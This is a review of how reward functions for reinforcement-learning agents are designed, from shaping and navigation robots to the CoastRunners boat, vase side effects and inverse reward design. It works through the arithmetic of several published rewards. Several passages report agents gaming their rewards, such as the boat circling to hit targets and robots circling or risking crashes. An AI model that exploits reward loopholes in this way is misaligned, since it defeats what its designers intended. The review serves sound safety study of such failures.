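| Rewarded mainly for actions it hadn't taken recently | 0.0745 | 13 |
| With a memory of where it had looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird with the designer's own reward ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than a bird moving at random. The successful reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to taking actions the bird had not taken recently from its current square. This made the bird explore the corridors systematically, which made up for most of its limited memory. A potential function of the bird's observations could not do this, because the reward was meant to change the bird's best policy into one that keeps exploring forever.

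When the bird could see the worm but could plan only a few steps ahead, a reward different from the designer's again helped. The advantage disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an unlimited learner gains nothing from a reward other than the designer's. If so, the right training reward depends on the learner, and a designer who improves the learner may have to choose the reward again.

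The researchers found these weights by testing many candidates in simulation. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that the exhaustive search in the 2009 paper does not scale and that computing the optimal reward remains a big challenge. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) proposed adjusting the reward gradually while the learner gains experience. The weights didn't always need to be exact. In the 2010 experiments, one set of rounded weights (0.25, −1 and 0.05) came close to the best possible result in two other worm-hunting environments, where the bird's model of its surroundings was wrong in places.

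### Reward as a training tool

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that people usually misunderstand what rewards are. The essay concerns methods that directly adjust a neural network to make some actions more likely in some situations. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that produced the action, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot can learn this way without representing the button, let alone aiming to have it pressed.

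Turner concludes that systems trained this way probably won't pursue reward as their main goal. Turner also argues that a reward function is not a kind of utility function and is better understood as a schedule for reinforcing behaviour, citing reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the idea that rewards represent preferences.

Some learning algorithms have been mathematically proven to end up with the best policy for their reward, which seems to count against the first conclusion. Turner answers that these proofs assume the learner tries everything often enough, and that a real system that did so would soon destroy itself.

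Readers were divided over Turner's essay. One early commenter agrees that learned policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but is sceptical about the particular ways Turner says they depart from pure optimisation. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states a system works towards from the metric used to judge its success in training. Once training stops, the system only works towards its target states, while a system that never stops learning also keeps adapting to the metric.

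The worm-hunting birds help to separate Turner's two conclusions. They are designed to choose the actions they calculate will bring the most reward, so they do optimise reward. But their reward still doesn't express what the designer wants, since the designer cares about worms and not about variety. A reward can therefore be a training tool even for a system that pursues nothing else.

The bicycle's behaviour fits either account. The learner may have found the policy with the highest return, or each rewarded stretch of the circle may have reinforced the steering that led to it. In both cases, working out which behaviour earns the highest return would have exposed the problem in advance, even if a learner doesn't always find that behaviour.

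A designer who uses the reward as a training tool still needs a separate measure of what they want. Singh and colleagues could pick one reward out of 3,240 only because they counted the steps on which the animal was fed. Without such a measure, a designer can't tell a useful thirst penalty from one that keeps the animal at the water. Khabibullaev and Dandekar switched off the added rewards when they tested their robots.

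Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can appear to work because it speeds up learning, even as it lowers the best performance the learner can reach. They recommend writing the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each. Published driving rewards often mix the two. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general danger of a reward that combines what people want with their beliefs about how to get it.

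Separating the measure of success from the agent's reward is easy when success means eating worms, because the designer can just count the worms eaten. To measure good driving, the designer still has to decide how much weight to give each of several goals.

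## Three navigation rewards worked through in numbers, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018, several groups trained wheeled robots in simulation and published reward functions simple enough to work out by hand. Three of these functions show how a few numbers set the trade-off between speed, turning and collisions, and how much the discount factor can change it.

### Five points for driving forward, one for turning

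Zamora, Gonzalez Lopez and colleagues (2016), in *Extending the OpenAI Gym for robotics*, presented a toolkit for training simulated robots. They tested it on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled research robot, which had to learn to drive around a walled circuit using only a laser scanner. The robot had three actions, and a run ended when it crashed or after 1,500 steps.

| Action or event | Motion | Reward |
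|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.3 m/s | 5 |
| Left or right turn | 0.05 m/s while turning 17 degrees per second | 1 |
| Crash | Run ends | −200 |

One crash cancels the reward from 40 forward steps or 200 turns. A robot that turns at every step until the limit earns 1,500 points. A robot that drives straight for n steps and then hits a wall earns 5n − 200. If the wall is more than 340 steps away, the plain sum of rewards is therefore higher for driving into it than for turning safely for the whole run.

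The learning algorithm didn't use the plain sum, because Zamora and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.9. Turning at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. The forward steps before a crash are worth 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), and the crash itself −200 × 0.9ⁿ, so the total is:

50 − 250 × 0.9ⁿ

This passes 10 when n reaches 18. Discounting reduces the distance from more than 340 steps to 18 by shrinking the crash penalty. A crash 18 steps ahead counts as about −30 and a crash 50 steps ahead as about −1, so avoiding the later one is worth no more than the reward for one turn now.

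A robot that learns well would instead drive up to the wall and then turn, which scores higher than either of these behaviors with or without discounting. The size of the penalty matters when the robot can't be sure what will happen. This robot often couldn't be sure, because it received only five distance readings, each a whole number. Suppose it can turn safely or drive forward with some chance of an immediate crash, and that it expects to drive straight from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, driving forward has the higher expected return if the chance of a crash is below 1.6%. Without discounting and with 1,000 steps still to come, the limit is 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,300, because a crash loses about 5,000 points of future driving in addition to the 200-point penalty. Discounting reduces that future loss to 45 points, which raises the tolerated risk twentyfold.

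Zamora and colleagues wrote that, with their reward for turning, a robot that turned on the spot could learn to spin constantly, since it would earn points without crashing. They also thought that a higher reward for turning would make the robot zigzag. They acknowledged that a different reward could prevent the spinning, but they considered their reward values the best for their circuit, so they gave the turning actions a small forward speed instead.

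The incentive remains, because the robot can still turn at every step. At 0.05 metres per second and 0.3 radians per second, it completes a circle with a radius of 17 centimetres every 21 seconds. It can collect the full 1,500 points anywhere that circle fits.

A robot that only circled would have scored 1,500, more than any average Zamora and colleagues report. They averaged the undiscounted reward over each block of 200 training runs, and the highest average was 805 with one learning algorithm (Q-learning) and 698 with the other (Sarsa), although these averages include crashes caused by random actions, which the robot kept taking throughout training in order to explore. But the robot was learning to maximise the discounted sum of rewards, which favours driving forward over circling. A robot that drives 200 forward steps and then crashes scores 800 before discounting and almost 50 after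 it, compared with a discounted score of 10 for circling.

The reward has no term for completing a lap, driving in a particular direction or keeping away from walls. The robot trained with Q-learning turned very close to the walls and lost no points for this unless it hit one.

Other people reused the numbers. Robohub's *Machine Learning with OpenAI Gym on ROS Development Studio* (2017) taught the reward unchanged. Miguel Angel (2018), in *Use OpenAI_ROS with Turtlebot2 Step by Step #Part 1*, kept the 5, 1 and −200 but changed much of what surrounded them. The tutorial's robot drives forward at 0.5 metres per second, can go backwards for −5 points, and counts as having crashed when a laser reading falls below half a metre. The step limit and discount factor are different too, which changes how far away a wall has to be before driving into it ranks above endless turning:

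| Version | Step limit | Discount factor | Forward steps needed, undiscounted | Forward steps needed, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zamora and colleagues | 1,500 | 0.9 | 341 | 18 |
| Miguel Angel | 10,000 | 0.7 | 2,041 | 8 |

The tutorial's longer runs make a crash seem worse, but its lower discount factor reduces how much a crash affects the robot's choices. Using the same three rewards in both projects would therefore not encode the same preferences.

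### Distance driven, minus ten for a crash

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Monocular Vision based Obstacle Avoidance through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Turtlebot to avoid obstacles with a single camera. It learned in simulation and then drove around real rooms. Its reward at each step was:

r = v · cos(ω) · 0.2

Here v is the forward speed, either 0.2 or 0.4 metres per second, and ω is the turning rate, which can be 0, 15 or 30 degrees per second in either direction. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds. A collision subtracts 10 points and ends the run, which otherwise lasts 500 steps.

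When the robot drives straight, the cosine is 1 and the reward is simply the distance covered in metres. A collision therefore costs as much as 10 metres of driving. The cosine reduces the reward for turning, but not by much:

| Run | Return | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Straight at full speed, 500 steps | 40.0 | 100% |
| Circles with a radius of 1.5 m at full speed, 500 steps | 38.6 | 97% |
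| Circles with a radius of 0.76 m at full speed, 500 steps | 34.6 | 87% |
| Full speed, crash after 400 steps | 22.0 | 55% |
| Straight at half speed, 500 steps | 20.0 | 50% |

Without discounting, a fast robot that crashes after more than 375 steps scores higher than a half-speed robot that never crashes, because 0.08 × 375 − 10 = 20, which is the half-speed robot's score. If the fast robot's crashes are equally likely to come at any point in the run, its crashed runs average 10 points. It then earns more on average than the slow robot as long as fewer than two-thirds of its runs end in a crash. It seems unlikely that anyone building a robot to avoid obstacles would choose this ranking.

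Xie and colleagues do not give their discount factor. A value of 0.99 would lower the 375 steps to about 150, or 30 seconds of driving.

They describe the reward as designed to make the robot run as fast as possible and to penalise it for rotating on the spot. But a robot rotating on the spot has a forward speed of zero, so its reward would be zero whatever the cosine was, and their robot always moved forward at 0.2 metres per second or more. In practice the cosine only penalises curves, and it barely penalises gentle ones because a cosine is almost flat near zero. Turning at 15 degrees per second reduces the reward by 3.4%, and turning at 30 reduces it by 13.4%. Mondada and Floreano's turning penalty used a square root, which penalised even slight turns heavily.

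In the real-world tests, the robot did drive in loops. Xie and colleagues placed it in a cluttered room and tracked it with motion capture. It avoided the furniture, including boxes they moved between tests, but usually followed a similar path round the room. They explain that the reward favours driving straight over turning, so the robot took the loop with the least curvature, which let it keep its top speed.

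The arithmetic supports their explanation. No robot can drive straight for long in a closed room, and a wide loop at full speed loses only a few per cent of the maximum reward. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what Xie and colleagues wanted. The robot avoided obstacles, which was the stated task, and they list exploration and navigation as future work. The same loop would be useless for a robot that has to search a room or deliver something, and the reward gives no credit for reaching a destination or new places. It also has no term for clearance from obstacles, and it penalises a crash at full speed the same as one at half speed.

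### Points for arriving

Long, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave each robot somewhere to go. They trained groups of 20 and later 58 simulated robots to reach separate goals without hitting each other. The robots did not communicate, and each relied on its own laser scanner, its speed and the position of its goal. They could drive at up to 1 metre per second and turn at up to 1 radian (57 degrees) per second. The reward for each robot had four parts:

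- 15 for coming within 10 centimetres of the goal
- 2.5 for each metre closer to the goal, and −2.5 for each metre further away
- −15 for a collision
- −0.1 times the turning rate, for each step on which the robot turns faster than 0.7 radians per second

A collision cancels the reward for 6 metres of progress, and arriving earns as much as another 6 metres. Since the robot loses points for moving away, it can't profit from circling as the simulated bicycle did. The progress reward is almost a potential-based shaping reward, but it lacks the discount factor γ. With discounting, driving 1 metre closer and then 1 metre back would gain about 0.2 points, too little to outweigh the reward for arriving.

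The turning penalty applies only above 0.7 radians per second, and above that threshold the total penalty for a given turn is the same at any speed. A robot that turns faster loses more points per step but needs proportionally fewer steps. *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Long and colleagues, 2018), which uses the same reward, gives the length of a step as 0.1 seconds. At that step length, a robot turning faster than the threshold loses 1.57 points in a quarter turn, as many as it earns for 63 centimetres of progress.

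Long and colleagues state their objective as avoiding collisions and minimising the average time the robots take to arrive. The reward has no term for time. Without discounting, a robot that starts 10 metres from its goal earns 25 points for progress and 15 for arriving, whether the trip takes ten seconds or ten minutes. Only the discount factor, which they set to 0.99, makes a quicker arrival rank higher. The table shows what it does to five runs that start 10 metres from the goal:

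| Run | Undiscounted return | Return with a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at full speed | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Arrives at half speed | 40.0 | 12.8 |
| Full speed, collides just before the goal | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Full speed, collides after 5 m | −2.5 | 0.8 |
| Stands still | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Standing still scores higher than moving 5 metres and then colliding if the rewards are simply added up. Discounting reverses the order, because the robot earns the points for progress straight away, while the collision comes five seconds later and its penalty shrinks from 15 to about 9.

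Discounting has an even larger effect on risky choices. Suppose the robot can arrive safely at half speed or drive at full speed and risk a collision halfway. The undiscounted return is no higher when the robot arrives sooner, so even the smallest risk makes the fast option worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fast option ranks higher until the chance of a collision reaches 41%. If the risk is of a collision just before the goal, the threshold is 77%.

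Following Knox's advice to leave discounting out of the task definition would require another change here. The discount is the only reason to hurry, so without it the designers would have to add a penalty for each second. To set the size of that penalty, they would have to decide how many seconds of delay are as bad as one collision. Using a discount factor let them avoid making that decision explicitly.

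The trained robots were much safer than these limits might suggest. In tests where they started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side, every robot in groups of up to 15 arrived without a collision, and 96.5% did in groups of 20. A conventional method that knew every robot's exact position and speed managed 78% in the largest groups. The trained robots also averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 metres per second, close to their top speed. A robot in these tests could usually be both fast and safe, so it seldom faced the choices where the reward function appears to favour reckless behaviour. A poor exchange rate between speed and safety can go unnoticed as long as training and testing don't force a choice between them.

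Fan and colleagues found that their robots sometimes behaved oddly, taking a curved path across open space or wandering around a goal that was already close. They attribute this to the learning process rather than the reward, because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random almost never produces a perfectly straight line in training. But the reward gives little incentive to take the shortest path. If the robot never turns faster than 0.7 radians per second, a path 10% longer than necessary leaves the undiscounted return unchanged and lowers the discounted return by only about 5%.

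To fix this, the designers left the reward unchanged and added two controllers. A conventional controller steers the robot when the way is clear, and a cautious version of the learned policy, with a lower speed limit, steers when an obstacle is very near. The learned policy handles everything else. The designers set the switching distances by hand, which kept the switching decision out of the reward, much as the stopping rule in the dynamic window approach kept the most important safety decision out of the weighted sum.

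The reward also has no term for clearance, so a robot receives no penalty for passing another with a centimetre to spare. It also receives no penalty for making others wait, even though the stated objective is the average arrival time of the whole group. The penalty for hitting a wall is the same as for hitting another robot, so a designer who wanted to use this reward among people would have to decide how large the penalty for hitting a person should be.

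### A nine-term reward from 2026

Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, trained a service robot to cross a 10-by-10-metre room full of simulated pedestrians, and published every term of the reward. The robot receives 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 50 if it hits a person or a wall or runs out of time after 20 seconds. Nine smaller terms apply along the way, covering progress, closeness to people, time, fast turning, closeness to walls, imminent collisions, arrival, forward motion and facing the goal while moving.

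The weights range from 0.05 to 7, but they can't be compared directly because the terms have different units and the designers multiply everything except the final 50 points by the length of a step, 1/60 of a second. They state that a metre of progress is worth 0.5. The term for facing the goal rewards the same metre again. It multiplies the robot's speed by the extent to which it faces the goal, and for a robot that can only drive forwards, that product is the speed at which it approaches the goal. This adds another 1 point per metre, so a metre of progress is really worth 1.5. Expressed in metres of progress, the main quantities come out as follows:

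| Event | Points | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | +50 | 33 m |
| Collision or timeout | −50 | 33 m |
| One second with a person 1 m away, measured between centres | −3.8 | 2.6 m |
| Reaching the goal at once instead of at the time limit | +0.0017 | 1 mm |
| One second of turning at the maximum rate | −0.00016 | 0.1 mm |

Unlike the three earlier rewards, this one meaningfully penalises the robot for being too close to people. Driving towards the goal at full speed earns 1.65 points a second, including a small bonus for forward motion, but the robot loses more than that when a person is closer than about 1.3 metres.

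In Malmir and colleagues' reward, the terms for time and turning have practically no effect. They say that the time term is small next to the final reward, and that the penalty on fast rotation is meant to help limit abrupt movements, which could disturb an arm mounted on the robot. They did not measure whether it does. Getting 2 millimetres closer to the goal earns enough to offset the penalty for spinning at the maximum rate for the entire 20 seconds. In Long and colleagues' reward, a fast quarter turn cancels the reward for 63 centimetres of progress. Someone reading only the list of terms would conclude that both groups cared about smooth turning.

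The collision penalty now cancels the reward for 33 metres of progress instead of 6, in a room where the goal is at most 7 metres away. But the timeout penalty is just as large, so if the robot would otherwise run out of time, any chance of arriving justifies any risk of a collision. Without a timeout penalty, pressing on would be better than waiting only if the chance of success were above 50%. In training, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the robot could still have received to the timeout penalty, so the effective penalties are not exactly equal.

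The discount factor is 0.995, higher than Long and colleagues' 0.99, but this robot makes 60 decisions a second instead of 10. A reward therefore loses 26% of its value per second here, compared with 10% there. Suppose the robot can go now and risk a collision at the moment it would have arrived, or wait one second and arrive safely. Counting only the 50-point rewards, going now ranks higher if the chance of a collision is below 13%. The same calculation for Long and colleagues' reward, counting only arrival and collision, gives about 5%. At the start of a run, the penalty for a timeout 20 seconds later is worth only 0.12 points, so the early incentive to keep moving comes mostly from the shrinking value of arrival.

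Malmir and colleagues tested the robot in 10,000 runs at each crowd size:

| Pedestrians | Reached the goal | Hit a person | Hit a wall | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

They think the most plausible explanation for both the low timeout rate and the high collision rate is that the reward function favours forward motion and penalises a timeout as heavily as a collision. This discourages waiting, even though a temporary stop would be the safer failure among real people. They did not retrain the robot with a smaller timeout penalty, so this explanation is untested.

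The simulated pedestrians also contributed to the collisions, because they steer around a robot they have noticed but don't slow down for it. In 78% of the collisions in the largest crowd, the person was approaching faster than the robot was. When the researchers added a rule that stopped the robot whenever a collision was possible within two seconds, the collision rate rose to 30.9%, because people walked into it. A reward that made waiting more attractive might therefore have helped little in this simulation. Malmir and colleagues conclude that making the robot safer requires simulated pedestrians that yield realistically and an explicit limit on collisions, not just a reward weight.

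### Other rewards from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still set their main weights by hand, and the weights still differ enormously. *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025) awards 2,000 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 200 for a collision, and both end the run. On those two numbers alone, an attempt with a 10% chance of success and a 90% chance of a collision averages +20, so it ranks above an outcome worth 0. Leaving the walkable area also ends the run but subtracts only 10 points, so a robot about to hit something would lose far fewer points by driving off the path, no matter what is beside the path.

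*OpenSocInt* (2026) gives 500 points for reaching the goal, −500 for a collision, and a penalty of 5 for each step. The penalty for a collision equals that for 100 steps. Leaving aside the terms for direction and closeness to people, crashing at once scores higher than reaching the goal after more than 200 steps. However, the printed formula subtracts a step weight that is already listed as −5, so implementing it literally would give the robot 5 points for each step.

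Designers seem more alert to loopholes, at least in these papers. The robot in *Adaptive Policy Switching of Two-Wheeled Differential Robots for Traversing over Diverse Terrains* (2026) earns a reward the first time it enters each smaller circle around its target, so it gains nothing by leaving and re-entering. *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026) states which of its added rewards come from a potential and which don't. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) explains that its designers avoided a per-step reward ranging from −1 to 0 because the robot might have learned to crash immediately to end the losses. *GLST* (2026) describes a collision penalty that can increase with the force of the impact, whereas none of the rewards from 2016 to 2018 took force into account.

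These papers are too few to represent the whole field, and some researchers now learn rewards from people or let users adjust the weights after training. For hand-written rewards, explanations have improved more than the methods for choosing the numbers. Designers now often say what a term is for and which loophole it closes, but they seldom calculate how much of one outcome it trades for another.

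A designer's explanation sometimes shows that a number in a reward function wasn't meant as a preference. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) trains a policy to find its way through a maze and subtracts 0.5 points for touching a wall. The designers kept this penalty moderate because a robot with a larger one avoids walls altogether and never learns to go through gaps, while a robot with a smaller one slides along them. They also give 0.02 points per step for moving forward, so that the robot doesn't stand still to avoid collisions. If these numbers were preferences, one touch of a wall would be exactly as bad as 25 steps without the forward bonus. The designers chose them for their effect on learning, which a reader couldn't tell from the formula alone.

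## Treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, 2016 to 2018

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to steer a boat in the video game CoastRunners, where players earn points by hitting targets along a race course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race quickly. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn the boat in a large circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the program still scored 20% more on average than human players. Its score was higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

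DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. The boat does resemble the bicycle that rode in circles, since neither lost points while circling. But a shaping reward is added to a reward for the task itself, and CoastRunners doesn't directly reward progress along the course. The score works for human players because nearly all of them already want to finish the race, whereas the program had only the score to guide it.

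### Omission as indifference

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argue in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path, because the reward in effect gives the vase a weight of zero.

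The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such accident. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people's surroundings already suit them fairly well and a random change is more likely to make things worse than better.

They considered several general remedies and found problems with each. A robot that loses points for any change to its surroundings would also try to stop people from changing things. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing avoids this, but suddenly doing nothing can be dangerous when the robot is carrying a heavy box. The size of a change also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constantly changing if the description includes the position of its blades, but not if it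 only includes whether the fan is on.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) suggested leaving a robot uncertain about its reward, with starting probabilities that make a random change to its surroundings more likely to be bad than good. The paper did not work out what such a robot should learn from the reward its designer wrote.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that a designer picks a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The choice is therefore strong evidence about what the designer wants in those environments, but weak evidence about anything that never came up in them.

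The idea builds on inverse reinforcement learning, for which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward, while the inverse method infers a reward that would explain demonstrations of good behaviour. Many different rewards can explain the same demonstrations, which makes it hard to find the right one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the same kind of inference to a written reward instead of a demonstration.

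They compare it to the way people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could have said "all". The robot similarly considers what the designer could have written instead.

The inference needs a model of how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer usually picks a reward that works well in the design environment, but sometimes makes mistakes:

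P(p | w) = exp(β · V(p, w)) / Z(w)

Here w is the intended objective, as a list of weights, and p is the proxy reward that the designer wrote. V(p, w) is the value, measured by w, of what a robot following p would do in the design environment. β (beta) measures how good the designer is at choosing. If β is 0, the designer picks at random, and if β is 1, each extra point of value makes the designer about 2.7 times as likely to choose a reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the rewards the designer could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

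Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

P(w | p) ∝ P(p | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the probability of each intended objective before the robot sees the written reward. The result, P(w | p), is its probability afterwards.

### An example with lava

Suppose the designer tests the robot on a map with two routes to a target. One crosses 4 squares of grass, and the other goes around the grass on 8 squares of dirt. Each square of dirt is worth −1. The designer might value each square of grass at −1 or −3 and each square of lava at −1 or −20, which makes four possible objectives. The designer can write any of these four as the reward, and writes −3 for grass and −1 for lava. The map contains no lava, and −1 is the default for any kind of square.

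With this reward, the robot takes the dirt route. The dirt route is worth −8 under all four objectives, so its value alone can't separate them. The difference lies in what the designer could have had instead:

| Intended objective | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass −3, lava −1 | −8 | −12 | 25% | 49.1% |
| Grass −3, lava −20 | −8 | −12 | 25% | 49.1% |
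| Grass −1, lava −1 | −8 | −4 | 25% | 0.9% |
| Grass −1, lava −20 | −8 | −4 | 25% | 0.9% |

Two of the four possible rewards lead to the dirt route, and the other two lead across the grass. If grass is worth −3 to the designer and β is 1, the chance that they write this reward is e⁻⁸ / (2e⁻⁸ + 2e⁻¹²), or 49.1%. If grass is worth only −1, the chance is e⁻⁸ / (2e⁻⁸ + 2e⁻⁴), or 0.9%, because a different reward would have led to a route worth 4 points more to them. All four objectives started out equally likely, so in this example their updated probabilities equal these chances.

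The robot can now be 98% sure that the designer wants it to avoid grass. The designer also wrote a number for lava, but the probability that lava is worth −20 is still 50%, because any other number would have led to the same behaviour on that map.

Calculating Z(w) on a real problem takes a great deal of computing, because the robot has to work out the best behaviour for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a random sample of the possible rewards. The second works out how the robot would behave in the design environment under the written reward, then runs inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated that behaviour β times.

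### Planning for the worst case

The robot still has to decide what to do about the remaining uncertainty. Suppose it arrives at a new map where the direct route crosses 3 squares of dirt and 1 of lava, while a detour takes 16 squares of dirt:

| How the robot values lava | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written (−1) | −4 | −16 | Direct |
| Average of the candidates (−10.5) | −13.5 | −16 | Direct |
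| Worst of the candidates (−20) | −23 | −16 | Detour |

Averaging over the possible objectives is the same as following a single reward with average weights, so it ignores how uncertain those weights are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. In this example, the detour gains 7 points if lava is worth −20 and loses 12 if it is worth −1.

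Under the worst-case rule, the robot takes the detour however unlikely the bad candidate is. Averaging would also lead to the detour if the robot initially assigned −20 twice the probability of −1. Amodei and colleagues suggested something close to this averaging, but it requires someone to choose the starting probabilities.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose a robot has two actions, and the designer scores both relative to the second, which therefore gets 0 under every candidate objective. The robot will take the second action unless the first is better under all of them. If the designer scores both relative to the first action, the robot will favour the first instead. The choice of reference point wouldn't affect a robot that maximised its average score across the candidate objectives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average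 behaviour in the design environment worked best. They expect the best choice to vary by situation.

A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the average. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it in a small grid where the robot learns from demonstrations and one square has an unknown reward. Going through that square has an average value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going round. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the 8.0 to 2.7, so the robot goes round. The multiple of two is another hand-picked number, and it sets how much expected reward the robot gives up to avoid a risk. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also treats the written reward as imperfect, and reduces rewards where both models and people are uncertain.

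### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The design maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered it. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but lava never appeared during design.

A second version imitated the boat race, where scoring points usually, but not always, goes with winning. The robot had two sensors that always agreed on the design maps. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that follows the written reward literally may drive to the lava if it is closer than the real target. If the robot uses the inference instead, it recognises that the designer could equally well have put the weight on the other sensor, so it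 heads for a target that both sensors identify.

In the harder versions, the robot had no indicator for lava. Instead, it received 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. The written reward was based only on examples of dirt, grass and the target, so its value for lava was arbitrary.

Combining the inference with worst-case planning kept robots out of the lava in the simple versions, and worked nearly as well when the reward was a weighted sum of the 50 raw numbers. Robots did much worse, with or without the inference, when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target.

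These results show that the method works when its assumptions hold. In every experiment, the researchers either drew the proxy rewards at random or set them themselves, so the experiments couldn't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the formula assumes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) called the results promising for avoiding side effects "on toy problems", which seems right.

### A separate reward for each environment

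In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the same inference to make rewards easier to write, and tested the method with people. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their test environments, but a change that fixes the behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a different reward for each environment. The software then multiplies the likelihoods from all the environments to find weights that explain all the designer's choices.

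The separate rewards don't have to agree, because the method uses each one only to find out which behaviour the designer wants in that environment. Suppose a designer's rewards make the robot cross 8 squares of dirt instead of 4 of grass on one map, and 4 squares of grass instead of 20 of dirt on another. If the designer is perfectly consistent, they consider a square of grass worse than 2 squares of dirt but not as bad as 5. This holds even if they wrote −3 for grass on the first map and −4 on the second.

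In the first study, 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk used sliders to set weights for a robot in five grid environments. Each person worked first with one environment at a time and then with all five at once. In the second study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. In both studies, participants saw the path the robot should take and adjusted the weights until the robot took it. The researchers then measured regret, which is how far the robot's behaviour in new environments fell short of the best possible.

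Averaged over both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing a single reward and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants also found it easier. To check that the gain didn't come from the inference alone, Ratner and colleagues applied the inference to the single rewards too. This reduced their regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

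They also looked for conditions in which the advantage disappears, using several hundred more sessions in the grid environments:

- With five types of terrain in total, separate rewards helped most when each environment contained three or four of them. With only two, the task was easy either way, and with all five, writing a reward for one environment was about as hard as writing one for all of them.
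- With five environments, separate rewards saved time. With three, seven or nine, the difference in time was not significant, although regret was still lower.
- When few sets of weights produced the right path in each environment, the reduction in regret was smaller and no longer significant.

These studies offer better evidence than Lavaland because real people chose the weights. But the participants already knew how the robot should behave, so the studies measured how well people can find weights that produce a given behaviour. A designer of a delivery robot also has to decide whether a detour is worth taking, and splitting the work by environment may or may not make that decision easier.

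### Why designers can't list every case

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the worker earns for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars concluded decades ago that such contracts are normally impossible to write. For example, a seemingly complete promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

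Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers can't think of every circumstance, and considering more of them takes time that they may reasonably prefer to spend elsewhere. Just as courts can't enforce terms about things that nobody can verify, learning systems can't follow rewards for things that nobody knows how to measure. Some people leave gaps in contracts on purpose because they expect to know more later, and a designer might plan to revise a reward for the same reason. They conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

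The comparison also has a consequence for choosing weights. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that rewarding the easily measured part of a job as strongly as possible can be a mistake. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, a car's speed is easier to measure than how well it cooperates with other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may have to give speed a smaller weight so that it doesn't overwhelm an unreliable measure of cooperation. If they are right, this could be true even when the designer knows exactly how much speed is worth.

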